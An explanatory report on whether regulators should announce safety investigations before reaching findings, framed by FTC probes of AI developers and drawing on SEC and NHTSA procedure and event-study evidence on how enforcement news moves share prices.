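# Should regulators disclose ongoing safety investigations into AI developers?

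## How investigations proceed and how the public learns of them

In 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, opened an investigation into whether AI systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers endanger consumers. The public learned of it from the New York Post on September 30, and an FTC official then confirmed the story (Capelouto and Gold, *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*, 2026).

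A regulator can announce a safety investigation when it opens, wait until it has reached a conclusion about the firm, or stay silent throughout. An early announcement may warn people who use the product, and the prospect of one may keep other firms careful. But it also puts the firm under suspicion before anyone has shown that it did something wrong, and some of these firms are never charged. AI regulation has only a short record, so most of the evidence comes from finance, where economists have studied enforcement news for decades.

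News stories tend to use the following terms loosely. An investigation is a regulator's formal gathering of evidence on whether a named party broke a rule. A finding is a charge, sanction, settlement or decision in which the regulator states what it concludes the party did wrong. Early disclosure means making an investigation and its target public before a finding. A regulator that ends an investigation without a finding has closed it without action.

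### From a tip to a finding

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces the law on shares and other investments, publishes the manual that its investigators use, so its process is the easiest of any agency's to follow from start to finish. The law firm Cooley reports in *Updated SEC Enforcement Manual Emphasizes Engagement and Transparency* (2026) that the SEC updated the manual in February 2026 for the first time since 2017.

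Many cases begin with a tip, a referral from another agency or a newspaper article. Under the SEC's manual, staff who find the information credible open a preliminary review called a "matter under inquiry". They may open one on partial information because its purpose is to learn whether a full investigation would be worth the effort. As a rule, they close it or convert it to a full investigation within sixty days.

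Staff consider more factors before converting an inquiry into an investigation, including whether the facts suggest fraud or other serious misconduct, how much investors may have lost, and whether the conduct is continuing. Some other factors on the SEC's list have little to do with how likely the firm is to be guilty, such as whether the subject is a current priority or whether the case would make the agency visible in a community that hardly knows it. No court reviews the decision. The SEC doesn't need probable cause to open an investigation, and a company has no legal means of challenging the opening, as the law firm Latham & Watkins explains in *SEC Investigations* (2022). The existence of an investigation is therefore fairly weak evidence against its target, which limits what the public could learn from an announcement at this stage.

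Staff then gather evidence, at first by asking for it. To compel documents or testimony, they need a formal order from the agency's commissioners, which empowers named staff to issue subpoenas. Similarly, the FTC can issue a civil investigative demand, and the European Commission can send a request for information. A subpoena comes early in an investigation, though it can sound grave in a headline. The SEC says a formal order "does not represent a determination that any violations have occurred", and staff often state in their letters that a request implies no negative view of anyone.

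If the evidence points to a violation, staff usually send the target a Wells notice. The practice dates from 1972 and is named after John Wells, who chaired the committee that inspired it. In the notice, staff set out the charges they have provisionally decided to recommend and invite a reply. The recipient normally has four weeks to argue, in up to 40 pages or a 12-minute video, that the SEC should not bring the case. Staff can skip the notice when they have to move fast, or when a warning might give someone time to move money out of reach. The commissioners then vote in private.

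After a vote to proceed, the SEC files a lawsuit or starts a proceeding before its own administrative judges, sometimes with a settlement already agreed, and posts the documents on its website. The charge states the agency's conclusion, which the firm can still contest.

Staff can also drop a case at any point, which does not mean they decided the firm was innocent. They may close a matter under inquiry because the facts show no likely violation, or because pursuing it would be a poor use of resources for some other reason. The firm may not learn that the case is over. The 2026 manual "encouraged" staff to send a termination letter to any party that handed over significant material, as the law firm Venable notes in *SEC Formalizes Enforcement Process Reforms in Updated Manual* (2026). Staff are not required to send the letter, and the public sees it only if the party publishes it.

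### How word gets out

An investigation can become public in five ways: the regulator announces it, the company discloses it, somebody leaks it, a court filing reveals it, or the regulator publishes a finding. The regulator fully controls only the announcement and the finding.

No US rule specifically requires a listed company to report an SEC investigation. Its managers have to judge whether the investigation is material, or important enough to matter to investors. If it is, the company either files a special report at once (Form 8-K) or waits for its next quarterly or annual report. Accounting rules can also require disclosure, since a company must describe a possible loss in the notes to its accounts once the chance of that loss is more than remote. Latham & Watkins lists reasons to disclose earlier than the law requires, including the risk of a leak, the chance that the SEC will start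 contacting customers, and credibility with investors. A company may decline to comment, but it must not falsely deny that an investigation exists. The investigations disclosed this way are presumably weighted toward those that managers thought serious or likely to come out anyway.

An investigation can leak without anyone breaking a rule. When an investigator asks a supplier or customer for documents, that person learns of the investigation. In SEC cases, neither the people contacted nor the company has a duty to keep it confidential, so they may tell the press. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) broke the news of the FTC's subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic on October 15, 2026. A spokesperson then confirmed the subpoenas to CBS News but declined to say more (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026).

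Court filings can expose an investigation long before any charge. If the recipient of an SEC subpoena refuses to comply, the agency has to ask a federal court to order compliance, and that request normally goes on the public docket. Without such a filing, the public hears of the investigation only when the agency makes a finding, and may never hear of it if the case closes without action.

Official silence binds only officials, so an investigation can still become public. The SEC notes in its manual that most people who receive a Wells notice have known about the investigation for some time, in some cases from news articles alleging misconduct. Once a story is out, official silence leaves the public to rely on other accounts. It can also hurt the target, because a regulator that will neither confirm nor deny an investigation will not tell the public that a rumored case was minor or has ended.

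### Two opposite defaults

The SEC keeps its investigations non-public unless its commissioners order otherwise. According to its *Investor Bulletin*, staff will not confirm or deny that an investigation exists until the agency brings charges, and they give no updates on pending ones. Even when a complaint comes through the office of a member of Congress, staff should not tell that office whether they have opened, or will open, an investigation.

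The SEC cites effectiveness and privacy as its reasons for keeping investigations confidential. An older SEC web page, *Investigations by the Securities and Exchange Commission*, explains that an announcement might lead someone to destroy important documents, and that confidentiality protects the reputations of firms and individuals when the SEC finds no wrongdoing.

The worry about evidence is strongest at the start, before the target knows it is being investigated. Once the firm has received a subpoena, it learns nothing new from a public announcement, although the announcement might still alert other people with something to hide. The worry about reputation lasts until the case ends, so a regulator that wants to justify months or years of silence has to rely mainly on that.

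The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, by contrast, publishes a brief description of an investigation, called an "opening resume", when it decides to look into a possible defect, as the law firm Honigman explains in *Navigating NHTSA*. The agency later adds its information requests, its correspondence with the manufacturer and a closing resume to the public file, after staff have removed trade secrets and personal details. According to NHTSA's *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls*, the agency also attaches the investigation to the vehicle's entry in its database, where anyone who searches for that model will see it. A few reports can be enough to start an investigation. On November 13, 2026, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, the first stage of a defect investigation, after five reports about magnetic chest clips.

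NHTSA has been less explicit than the SEC about why it works this way. *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process* (2023), an audit by the US Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General, comes closest to giving a reason. It lists transparency among NHTSA's core values and describes investigations as the agency's main method of "publicly assessing" whether a defect poses an unreasonable risk. A practical motive also seems likely. In *Risk-Based Processes for Safety Defect Analysis and Management of Recalls* (2020), NHTSA wrote that it relies heavily on the public to report safety concerns and receives more than 6,000 complaints a month. Announcing an investigation can both warn drivers and prompt them to report more problems. The SEC's fear about evidence also has less force here, because even a manufacturer that destroys documents cannot quietly remove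 a fault from cars it has already sold.

NHTSA's openness is limited, partly because it uses the word "investigation" for only a small part of its work. In 2019 it received 75,267 complaints and oversaw 966 recalls but opened only 88 formal investigations, often because manufacturers agreed to a recall after discussions with the agency. Much of the scrutiny takes place before there is anything to announce. NHTSA has also been slow to post its files. The Inspector General's auditors checked 13 preliminary evaluations from 2018 and 2019 and found that 54 percent lacked at least one document that should have been on the public website.

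Delays matter more when investigations are public, because the manufacturer remains under public suspicion throughout the delay. NHTSA's preliminary evaluations in the auditors' 2018–2019 sample had been open for an average of 617 days, against a target of 120 days at the time. The agency now aims for eight months.

NHTSA publishes when it closes a case as well as when it opens one, so the public can see when a manufacturer is no longer under investigation. This allowed Damavandi and Astvansh (2024) to collect by hand every defect investigation that the agency opened and closed against 187 manufacturers between 2009 and 2021. Nobody could build such a list from the SEC's website, because the SEC posts only the cases it brings. When investigations are confidential by default, those that came to nothing are the hardest to study, yet they matter most for judging whether early disclosure is fair.

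### What early disclosure puts at stake

Whether early disclosure is worthwhile depends on how much misconduct firms avoid because they expect publicity, how much investors, customers and others gain from knowing sooner, and how much value, business and reputation companies lose to investigations that close without action. People who know sooner can sell their shares, stop using a product, or report an incident of their own.

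When a regulator chooses when to disclose an investigation, it has to trade early warning against strong evidence and protection for firms. An announcement on the day an investigation opens gives the public the longest warning but rests on the least evidence. Each month of waiting strengthens the evidence and spares firms whose cases collapse in the meantime, but it leaves the public exposed for longer if the suspicion is right.

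These quantities are hard to measure because most of the research is about announcements of findings, not announcements of investigations. Investors learn from a fine what the firm did, what it will pay and what private lawsuits may follow, but when a regulator announces that it has opened an investigation, they learn only that it has questions. A 10 percent drop in share price on the day of a fine therefore does not show how much the price would have dropped, if at all, on the day the investigation opened.

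Researchers can also underestimate a company's loss by looking only at the day it settles a case. If the company mentioned the SEC investigation in a quarterly report a year earlier, some of the loss came then.

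## What share prices do when enforcement news breaks

Most estimates of what enforcement news costs a company come from its share price. The price reflects what investors expect the company to earn, so it usually changes the same day they learn of an investigation or a fine. Share prices also move every day for unrelated reasons, so economists try to isolate the effect of one piece of news with a method called an event study.

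### How an event study works

The researcher starts by identifying the event date, the first day on which investors could have traded on the news. This is simple when a regulator issues a press release and much harder when word of an investigation gradually leaks out. The researcher then picks an event window, the days around that date over which to measure the price. A one-day window captures only the immediate reaction. A longer one also captures reactions to earlier leaks and investors' later reassessments, but every extra day adds more unrelated price movement.

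The next step is to estimate how the share would have moved without the news. Most studies do this with the market model. From daily prices before the event, the researcher fits a line that predicts the share's return (its percentage change in price over the day) from the return of the whole market. The slope of the line, b, shows how strongly the share responds to the market, and the constant, a, is the return it tends to earn on a day when the market stands still. The abnormal return is the part of the actual return, R, that the line does not predict:

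abnormal return = R − (a + b × market return)

Suppose that a is 0 and b is 1.2 for some company. On the day the news breaks, the market falls 1 percent and the company's shares fall 6 percent. The model predicts a fall of 1.2 percent, so the abnormal return is −6 − (−1.2) = −4.8 percent. If the company was worth $10 billion the day before, the news took $480 million off its value.

When the window covers several days, researchers add up each company's daily abnormal returns and average the totals across the sample. They then test whether chance could have produced that average. Suppose each company's shares move by about 2 percent on a typical day for company-specific reasons. The chance error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of companies, so it is about 1 percent with four companies and 0.2 percent with a hundred. Researchers divide the average abnormal return by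 this error. If the result is above about 2 or below about -2, they call the effect statistically significant, because chance alone would produce a result that extreme in fewer than one sample in twenty.

To find the reputational loss, the researcher subtracts the costs that the authorities and courts imposed. If fines and legal costs in the example come to $80 million, the remaining $400 million is reputational loss. The name is a little misleading, since the figure is calculated without measuring the company's reputation. It can include losses from customers leaving and lenders charging more, but also profits the company can no longer earn by breaking the rules.

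The subtraction also has a timing problem, because investors do not know on the day of the news what the company will pay. Researchers usually use the amount it eventually paid, assuming that investors guess correctly on average. That is reasonable once there is a finding, but when an investigation has just opened, investors will discount the penalty by the chance that it never comes. If they put that chance at one half, only $40 million of the $480 million reflects the expected penalty, and the reputational loss is $440 million.

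### Firms that regulators went on to charge

The most detailed stage-by-stage record of losses comes from US accounting cases. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, collected all 585 enforcement actions for false financial reporting that the SEC and the Justice Department began between 1978 and 2002. They calculated the one-day abnormal return each time the public learned something new. To do this, they subtracted the market's return from the share's, which is equivalent to using the market model with a set to 0 and b set to 1.

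Share prices usually fell most before any regulator appeared. They fell by 25.2 percent on average when a company gave its first sign of trouble, such as admitting an accounting irregularity or losing its auditor, and by another 14.4 percent when it later announced that it was under investigation. They fell by 9.6 percent on the regulator's first public action and 4.9 percent on the final resolution, so the drop on news of the investigation was about three times the drop on news of how the case ended. Prices fell by similar amounts whether the company reported an informal inquiry (15.8 percent) or a formal investigation (13.7 percent), though these are quite different stages of the SEC's process.

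The study compares cases in which the company had said nothing and the public first heard of federal involvement from the SEC or the Justice Department. Shares fell by 15.0 percent when that first announcement left the case open and by 6.7 percent when it also settled the case. Karpoff and colleagues suggest that the cases settled at once may have been less serious, or that investors may have had less to fear about what would come next. If the second explanation is right, part of the larger loss reflects uncertainty, and a regulator that waits until it can announce the outcome spares the company that part. The data cannot separate the two explanations, and the groups were small (64 and 53 announcements).

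Across all the announcements in a case, the average company lost 38 percent of its market value. The researchers attribute 8.8 percent of the total dollar loss to fines and class-action settlements, and 24.5 percent to what they call readjustment, the fall that brought prices inflated by false accounts back to where honest accounts would have put them. They estimate that the remaining two-thirds is reputational loss, which includes the time managers spend on the case and the cost of new controls. Regulators imposed monetary penalties on only 47 of the 585 companies, so counting only fines would miss most of the cost of enforcement.

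These numbers are very large, but the sample excludes cases that the SEC dropped. The 14.4 percent fall therefore describes companies where the suspicion proved strong enough to support charges, and most of them had already shocked investors with bad news of their own. Karpoff and colleagues also note that announcements of an investigation often include other information about earnings, asset values or management, so some of the fall is a response to that. The average fall for all companies under investigation is probably a good deal smaller.

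A second study, *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017), looks at the opposite arrangement, in which the regulator discloses nothing until it has finished. Between 2001 and early 2011 the UK's Financial Services Authority, then the country's main financial regulator, and the London Stock Exchange normally published a case only after establishing misconduct and setting the penalty. Investors learned what the company had done and what it would pay in one announcement, and shareholder lawsuits were almost unknown in the UK. This made it unusually easy to isolate the share price reaction to the announcement.

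"Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets" starts with 341 press statements and keeps the 83 that concerned listed companies or their subsidiaries. It then excludes 28 cases where the news had got out early, 7 where the amount of compensation was still unknown, 3 where the company had changed hands and 5 where other news about the company broke at the same time. For the remaining 40, the average abnormal return over the three days around the announcement was −1.68 percent. Fines averaged 0.15 percent of market value and compensation 0.12 percent, which leaves a reputational loss of 1.41 percent. That is about nine times the fines alone, the ratio people usually quote from this study, and about five times the fines and compensation together.

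The average combines two very different results. In the 26 cases where the company had wronged its own customers or investors, for example by selling them unsuitable products, the shares fell by 2.62 percent. In the 14 cases where the harm fell on outsiders, for example through weak checks on money laundering, they rose by 0.24 percent, which is indistinguishable from zero. This is consistent with a reputation effect, since people who deal with a company have more reason to change their terms when they learn that it cheats people like them than when the victims are strangers.

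The overall estimate is uncertain. Its test statistic was just under 2, so the true average fall could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about 3.3 percent. When Armour and colleagues restored the cases they had filtered out, bringing the total to 80, the average fall shrank to 0.92 percent and was no longer significant on one of their two tests. The difference between customers and outsiders remained in every version of the analysis.

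The gap between 1.7 percent in the UK and 14 or 25 percent in the US mostly reflects the kinds of case. The American companies had published false accounts, and many of them did not survive. The British companies were worth more than £23 billion on average, and most had broken conduct rules in one part of a large business. *When the Watchdog Speaks* (Zhang, Smales and Chan, 2025), which covers two decades of SEC press releases, also points to modest average effects. Share prices fell by about 0.8 percent in the week after releases about enforcement, with larger falls at speculative companies.

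### When the news is only that an investigation has begun

All of these figures come from cases that ended in a finding. The evidence on the effect of an investigation by itself is thinner, and much of it comes from European competition law. The European Commission generally doesn't announce that it has started investigating a suspected cartel. The public usually finds out when officials arrive unannounced at a company's offices to collect documents, in a dawn raid.

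Langus, Motta and Aguzzoni (2010), in *The effect of EU antitrust investigations and fines on a firm's valuation*, studied 48 dated raids on listed companies, after excluding those that investors might have anticipated, mainly because the US authorities already had a case open. On the day of the raid, the shares fell by about 1 percent more than the market model predicted. The loss was 1.9 percent over the seven days starting the day before the raid, and 4.8 percent over the 31 days starting 20 trading days before it. The researchers found no earlier hints of the raids in the *Financial Times*, so they could not explain why the shares were already falling. They offered 1.9 percent as the more cautious estimate.

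The final version of the study by Langus and colleagues, published in 2013, puts the average fall at 2.89 percent after a raid and 3.57 percent after a decision that the company broke the law, according to an abstract reposted by the law professor D. Daniel Sokol. A later paper, *Dawn Raids and Their Effect on the Stock Market* (2023), covers listed companies in cartel cases from 2001 to 2022 and attributes a fall of 2.04 percent to the raid, before the Commission's decision. Estimates of 2 to 3 percent for a raid therefore seem fairly robust. But the 2013 study drew its sample from the Commission's published decisions, so it includes only companies that the Commission went on to find against.

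China's securities regulator announces some investigations itself, which is closer to what early disclosure would mean elsewhere. Wu and Zhang (2014), in *Stock market reaction to regulatory investigation announcements*, found that shares fell by about 6 percent around the announcement of an investigation and by about 2 percent around the eventual sanction. Earlier studies of Chinese enforcement had looked only at the sanction, so they missed most of the loss. Shares fell further at companies whose accounts for the previous year showed more signs of manipulation. Investors apparently used what they already knew to guess which companies were probably guilty.

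A regulator may also choose which investigations to announce. *Strategic Public Shaming* (Zhang, 2018) found that when China's National Development and Reform Commission enforced the country's competition law, the way it disclosed an investigation depended on how cooperative the company had been. Shares fell significantly when the agency was the first to disclose. If investors understood the pattern, they learned from such an announcement that the company was under investigation and that it was resisting, so an event study measures their response to both.

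In 2024 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which succeeded the Financial Services Authority as the UK's conduct regulator, proposed to name more of the firms it was investigating, and firms objected that their share prices would fall. The FCA responded with its own figures in *Greater transparency of our enforcement investigations* (2024). Most of these show how share prices moved on days when the company, rather than the regulator, disclosed the investigation.

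The FCA found six listed or traded firms that had told the UK market about an investigation opened between 2021 and April 2024. It excluded two because trading in their shares was suspended. Of the other four, only the lender now called Vanquis saw its shares fall by more than 1 percent on the day of disclosure. They fell by 27.7 percent, which the FCA attributed mainly to the company's announcement, made at the same time, of compensation payments that threatened the solvency of one of its divisions. In a second set of six firms, all of which later faced a published outcome, share prices rose on the day of disclosure at three and fell at three. The largest fall was 6.05 percent, at Metro Bank.

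The third set deserves the most attention because the FCA made these announcements itself and later closed every case with no further action. In 2016 it named five life insurers or their groups on one day. Shares in Countrywide Assured's parent, by far the smallest of the five groups, fell by 5 percent. Lloyds fell by 0.94 percent, and Prudential, Old Mutual and Deutsche Bank rose. The simple average across the five was a fall of about a third of a percent.

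The FCA's figures can support only a weak conclusion. They are raw price changes, not adjusted for movements in the wider market. Barclays shares rose 8.72 percent on the day of its disclosure, probably not because of the investigation. The samples are also tiny. With four companies and ordinary daily movements of 2 percent, an average fall of 1 or even 2 percent would be indistinguishable from normal variation, so failing to see one is very weak evidence that there was none. The FCA concluded that an announcement can coincide with a fall in the share price but often doesn't. The data support that conclusion but give little indication of the size of the average effect.

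James Helme and Tom Middleton of the consultancy Grant Thornton also criticised the FCA's figures. In *Increased transparency in enforcement* (2024), a response to an earlier and shorter version of the FCA's analysis, they pointed out that three of the four firms in its sample had disclosed the investigation inside their annual financial statements, often several hundred pages in. A company has every reason to present such news quietly, whereas a regulator's press release would be about nothing else. They also examined 26 announcements by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, which already names firms when it opens a case. Shares fell by an average of 0.8 percent within one day and 1.7 percent within three, with a worst case of 8.4 percent. Helme and Middleton describe this work as preliminary, but it is probably the closest UK guide to how an FCA announcement would affect share prices.

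Their headline estimate is harder to accept. They applied the full range of results, up to the 6 percent from China, to the five largest listed firms that the FCA regulates, and concluded that naming one could reduce its value by between £0.4 billion and £3.1 billion. The upper figure assumes that a very large British company would lose the same percentage of its value as the average Chinese one did. Armour and colleagues found that larger companies tend to lose a smaller percentage.

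### Why early news can cost more than the finding

| News | Sample | Average abnormal return | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company says it is under investigation for false accounts | 230 announcements, US, 1978–2002 cases | −14.4% in one day | Karpoff and colleagues |
| Regulator or court resolves the same kind of case | 194 announcements | −4.9% in one day | Karpoff and colleagues |
| Regulator announces an investigation | 157 cases, China | about −6% | Wu and Zhang |
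| Regulator announces a sanction | China | about −2% | Wu and Zhang |
| Competition officials raid the company | 48 raids, EU | −1.9% over seven days | Langus and colleagues |
| Competition authority opens a case | 26 announcements, UK, 2020–2024 | −1.7% over three days | Helme and Middleton |
| Regulator announces a sanction with no earlier news | 40 cases, UK, 2001–2011 | −1.7% over three days | Armour and colleagues |

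Langus and colleagues set out a small model that explains why investors in the US and China reacted more to an unproven suspicion than to the conclusion. In the model, L is the total a company would lose if the case went all the way, including the fine and the profits from the illegal practice. The chance that officials raid the company is m, the chance that a raid leads to a decision against it is p, and the chance that the courts uphold the decision is q. Before the raid, investors who know the company's habits already mark it down by m × p × q × L. As each step happens, its probability drops out, so the markdown becomes p × q × L after the raid, q × L after the decision, and L once the courts uphold it.

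Suppose a company would lose $1 billion in market value (L) if a court upheld a decision against it. Investors put the chance of a raid at 10 percent (m), the chance of an adverse decision after a raid at 50 percent (p), and the chance that the court upholds the decision at 80 percent (q). Before any raid, the company's market value already includes a $40 million discount. The raid takes off another $360 million, the decision $400 million and the court judgment the last $200 million. If the Commission drops the case after the raid, the company regains the full $400 million. Each loss depends on how much the news changes the odds, so a finding that everyone expects moves the share price very little.

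The model can also be used to estimate the odds investors put on a sanction. If m is small, the ratio of the first fall to the second is p ÷ (1 − p). The Chinese figures of 6 and 2 percent then imply that investors expected about three investigations in four to end in a sanction. The final European figures imply somewhat less than one in two. These estimates are rough because they ignore leaks and assume that both falls reflect the same eventual loss. They suggest that an announcement does more damage where the public takes it as near-proof of guilt.

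The change in European reactions over time gives the model some support. The Commission's fines rose from 1998 onward, and the courts upheld more of its decisions. Over the 31-day window, raids lowered share prices by 2.2 percent in the earlier cases and 6.3 percent in the later ones. However, the size of the fine a company eventually paid did not predict how far its shares fell when it was raided. Armour and colleagues likewise found no link between the financial penalty and the reputational loss.

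In the model, early disclosure costs shareholders as a group almost nothing. A company that later receives a sanction takes its loss sooner, and one whose case the regulator drops gets its value back. Shareholders who sold in between would still lose. But the model assumes that every company under investigation has broken the law, and that a dropped case restores the company exactly to its former value. It therefore leaves out the hardest part of the problem, which is the possibility that a company is innocent or that customers leave during the investigation and don't return.

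### Why banks are different

A fall in the share price costs shareholders money but leaves most companies running. Banks are more exposed because they lend out most of the money that depositors can withdraw on demand. A bank can meet ordinary withdrawals from cash, but if many depositors leave at once, it has to sell loans and securities quickly, often below their value, and it can fail even if it was sound beforehand. Depositors who expect others to run therefore have a reason to run too, whether or not they believe the accusation. Deposit insurance removes most of that reason for small savers, but little of it for companies with balances above the insured limit.

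Jordan, Peek and Rosengren (2000) studied bank share prices during the US banking troubles around 1990, when regulators had begun to publish formal actions, which are binding orders or written agreements that require a bank to correct specific weaknesses. Share prices fell when regulators announced the actions, and they fell most at banks that had not already shown serious problems, where the news was most surprising. Other banks lost value too, but mainly those in the same region with similar loans, which looks more like investors drawing sensible conclusions about shared risks than like panic. However, a formal action is a finding that identifies the weakness, so investors can judge which other banks may share it. An announcement that an investigation has opened may give them much less information.

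*Law enforcement spillover effects in the financial sector* distinguishes two ways that news of misconduct at one firm can affect its peers' share prices. In the first, the news drags down peers indiscriminately. In the second, which the paper calls "informed regulatory contagion", investors reprice only the firms they now think are more likely to face a sanction themselves. The distinction matters for how much a regulator should disclose. The FCA observed that if it had announced its investigation of a Coinbase subsidiary without naming the firm, speculation might have hurt smaller crypto firms that had nothing to do with it.

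Recent British experience is mildly reassuring. The FCA says that many investigations into banks have become public before any settlement, and that it has found no sign that they endangered financial stability. Of the 40 companies that Armour and colleagues studied, 29 were financial firms, and the average loss was under 2 percent. But most of these cases concerned how a bank treated customers or checked for money laundering. Jordan, Peek and Rosengren's cases concerned whether the bank was financially sound, which is what large depositors care about most. The British record is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if a regulator announced that it was examining a bank's solvency.

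People other than shareholders also respond. Zhang and colleagues found that estimates of a company's default risk rose after SEC enforcement releases. For a bank, such a rise could increase its funding costs well before any depositor reads about the case.

### What a share price cannot settle

An event study needs a share price, so it cannot cover private companies. Even among listed companies, the gaps are large. Karpoff and colleagues counted 1,953 dates on which US regulators took some public step in their cases, but had usable prices for only 586 because many of the companies had been delisted by then. The delisted companies tended to be the worst performers, so the study almost certainly understates the whole sample's losses.

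It also misses whatever investors guessed in advance. In the European data, the largest single drop linked to the Commission's decisions came 20 trading days before them. Langus and colleagues attribute this to rumor, which is common in the final weeks of a case. The fall was 0.25 percent on the day of the decision, against 3.6 percent over the longer window.

The companies that disclose an investigation are also an unusual group. In only 253 of the 585 US actions did the company announce that it was under investigation. UK law, much like the US materiality rule, requires disclosure only when the news would be likely to move the share price significantly, so the FCA's data should overrepresent the more damaging investigations and make the measured falls larger. Companies can also choose the day and the wording, which should make the measured falls smaller. Nobody knows which bias is stronger.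 In any case, we would still not know how investors would react if a regulator announced an investigation that the company had judged too minor to mention.

The largest gap in the evidence is whether a fall in share price is deserved. A price can drop because investors correct a value that false accounts had inflated, because a cartel will no longer be able to overcharge, because customers now have good reason to distrust the company, or because people have overreacted to an accusation that will come to nothing. An event study measures only the combined effect. Langus and colleagues believe that the end of illegal profits explains most of the loss in their cases, since four-fifths of their observations were cartels. If so, the fall is evidence that enforcement works and shouldn't be called reputational damage. Armour and colleagues tested for this effect in the UK by comparing misconduct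 that clearly raised profits with misconduct that didn't. They found no difference in the losses, which favors reputation as the explanation there.

Appeals offer a partial test of whether a company's share price can recover. Langus and colleagues looked at 38 cases in which a European court annulled the fine or cut it by more than half. The shares rose by between 1 and 1.9 percent, after falling by between 5.5 and 8.4 percent in response to the raid and the decision combined. In the final version of the study, court judgments had no statistically significant effect. The courts mostly annulled these decisions on procedural grounds or over the size of the fine, so the company usually still had to stop what it was doing, and investors had no reason to expect the lost profits to return. The weak recovery therefore doesn't show that enforcement news does lasting harm even to companies that win.

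A cleaner test would follow companies whose cases closed without action and check whether their shares recovered. That is hard to do with this method because a case can stay open for years, and chance price movements add up over that time. A share that moves 2 percent on an ordinary day will typically move by about 30 percent over a year, which would hide a permanent loss of 3 percent at one company. Detecting such a loss would require a large sample of closed cases, far more than the FCA's five insurers.

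## What investors and the public gain from knowing early

An undisclosed investigation does no immediate damage to a company's share price, but anyone who buys the company's shares or products in the meantime lacks a fact that its managers already have. Researchers need a list of undisclosed investigations to measure the resulting harm, and the SEC does not publish one.

### What secrecy costs

For *Undisclosed SEC Investigations* (2021), Blackburne, Kepler and colleagues used the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request US government records, to get the targets and dates of all 12,861 formal investigations the SEC closed between January 2000 and August 2017. The SEC blacked out some names and declined to say what each case was about or how it ended. In their 2019 draft, they narrowed the list to 3,948 investigations of 2,814 companies on the main US stock exchanges, leaving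 out cases about securities trading. These investigations lasted just over three years on average. In an average year, 10 percent of listed companies were under investigation, while enforcement actions usually affect less than 1 percent.

The researchers searched company filings, press releases and news articles to see how many cases became public. They found that 19 percent were public within ten trading days of opening and 44 percent by the time the SEC closed them. These figures include cases revealed by leaks and news reports as well as by company statements, so the share that companies disclosed themselves was probably lower.

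Companies under investigation tended to do badly afterwards. One year after the investigation opened, the median company had trailed the market by 5.73 percent, and after two years by 9.35 percent. The gap was close to zero on the opening day and widened gradually, as one would expect if investors learned of the trouble bit by bit.

These two figures probably overstate what investors lost by not knowing. A few big winners pull up the market average, so the typical share lags the market even without an investigation. After allowing for size, debt and industry, companies under investigation returned about 3 percentage points a year less than other listed companies, and their profits were lower by 0.9 percent of assets. Some of this smaller gap may come from the investigation itself, through legal bills and distracted managers, or from the news getting out later. An announcement on the first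 day would have moved some of the loss forward without preventing it.

The study's best-known result is that insiders at some companies sold more shares than usual while an investigation was still secret. It covered insiders' trades in the 20 trading days before and after the opening of 2,771 investigations, all of which were still secret after ten trading days. There was no abnormal selling at the average company. But about 11 percent of the cases were severe, meaning that the company later had to correct its accounts because of fraud or its shares did exceptionally badly during the investigation. At those companies, the chance that an insider sold shares on a given day, normally 3 percent, rose by about half in the ten trading days after the opening. Officers such as chief executives and finance chiefs did the extra selling. Independent directors, who are less likely to hear of a subpoena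 at once, did not change their behavior.

The market did not react around the opening date, so the officers were probably not responding to public news. Their trades also did better than both those of other executives in the same industry and their own earlier trades. Still, the researchers identified the severe cases with hindsight, and an officer who knew that the accounts were false had a reason to sell even without a letter from the SEC. In the published version, Blackburne and colleagues write more cautiously that insiders trade "in conjunction with" the investigations, whereas in the draft they wrote that insiders traded on private information about them.

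The amount of extra selling was also small. In each of roughly 300 severe cases, the daily chance of a sale rose by about 1.5 percentage points for 11 days, which adds up to about 50 additional selling days over 17 years. The true total may be much larger, because the researchers did not examine trades at later stages, such as the arrival of a Wells notice. But a company can stop this kind of selling without telling the public. *Insider Trading and Undisclosed SEC Probes*, the researchers' summary for the CLS Blue Sky Blog, advises boards either to disclose an investigation or to bar the people who know of it from trading. It also asks the SEC for guidance on when an investigation is important enough that companies must disclose it.

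Some companies do disclose quickly. Blackburne and Quinn (2023), in *Disclosure Speed*, measured the time between managers learning of an SEC investigation and the news becoming public. Disclosure was about twice as fast at companies under close outside monitoring, 39 percent faster where the risk of lawsuits was high, and 28 percent slower where managers were hard to remove. These patterns suggest that managers weigh an immediate fall in the share price against the chance that someone else will break the news.

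When outsiders revealed an investigation before the company did, the bid-ask spread on its shares widened and stayed wider for at least three years after the case closed. The spread is the gap between the price at which dealers will buy a share and the price at which they will sell it, and it tends to widen when dealers fear that the people they trade with know more than they do. Companies whose managers disclosed an investigation went on to face fewer shareholder class actions. Disclosure may have reduced the lawsuits, but companies with less to hide may also have been more willing to disclose.

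A chief executive can also leave. *Jumping Ship* (Holzman, Kim and colleagues, 2024), a working paper revised in 2025, found that chief executives were more likely to depart while the public was unaware of an SEC investigation. Departures rose in the months before an investigation became public or, if it never did, shortly after it began. Those who left were as likely to find another job as chief executives who left companies the SEC was not investigating.

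The researchers conclude that executives leave early to protect their careers. However, boards may have pushed some of them out, and some of the undisclosed investigations may have been minor. The next employer cannot tell these cases apart. A listed company must report a chief executive's departure within four business days but need not give the reason, as the lawyers Stuart and Denning (2016) explain in *Disclosure Issues in SEC Enforcement Actions and Investigations*.

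### Why companies may stay silent

US securities law punishes misleading statements much more readily than silence. Investors who feel deceived usually sue under Rule 10b-5, the SEC's general antifraud rule. It prohibits false statements and also leaving out an important fact when the omission makes something the company did say misleading. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that this part of the rule does not cover a "pure omission", where the company says nothing on the subject. The Court compared the difference to that between a child who doesn't tell his parents he ate a whole cake and one who tells them he had dessert.

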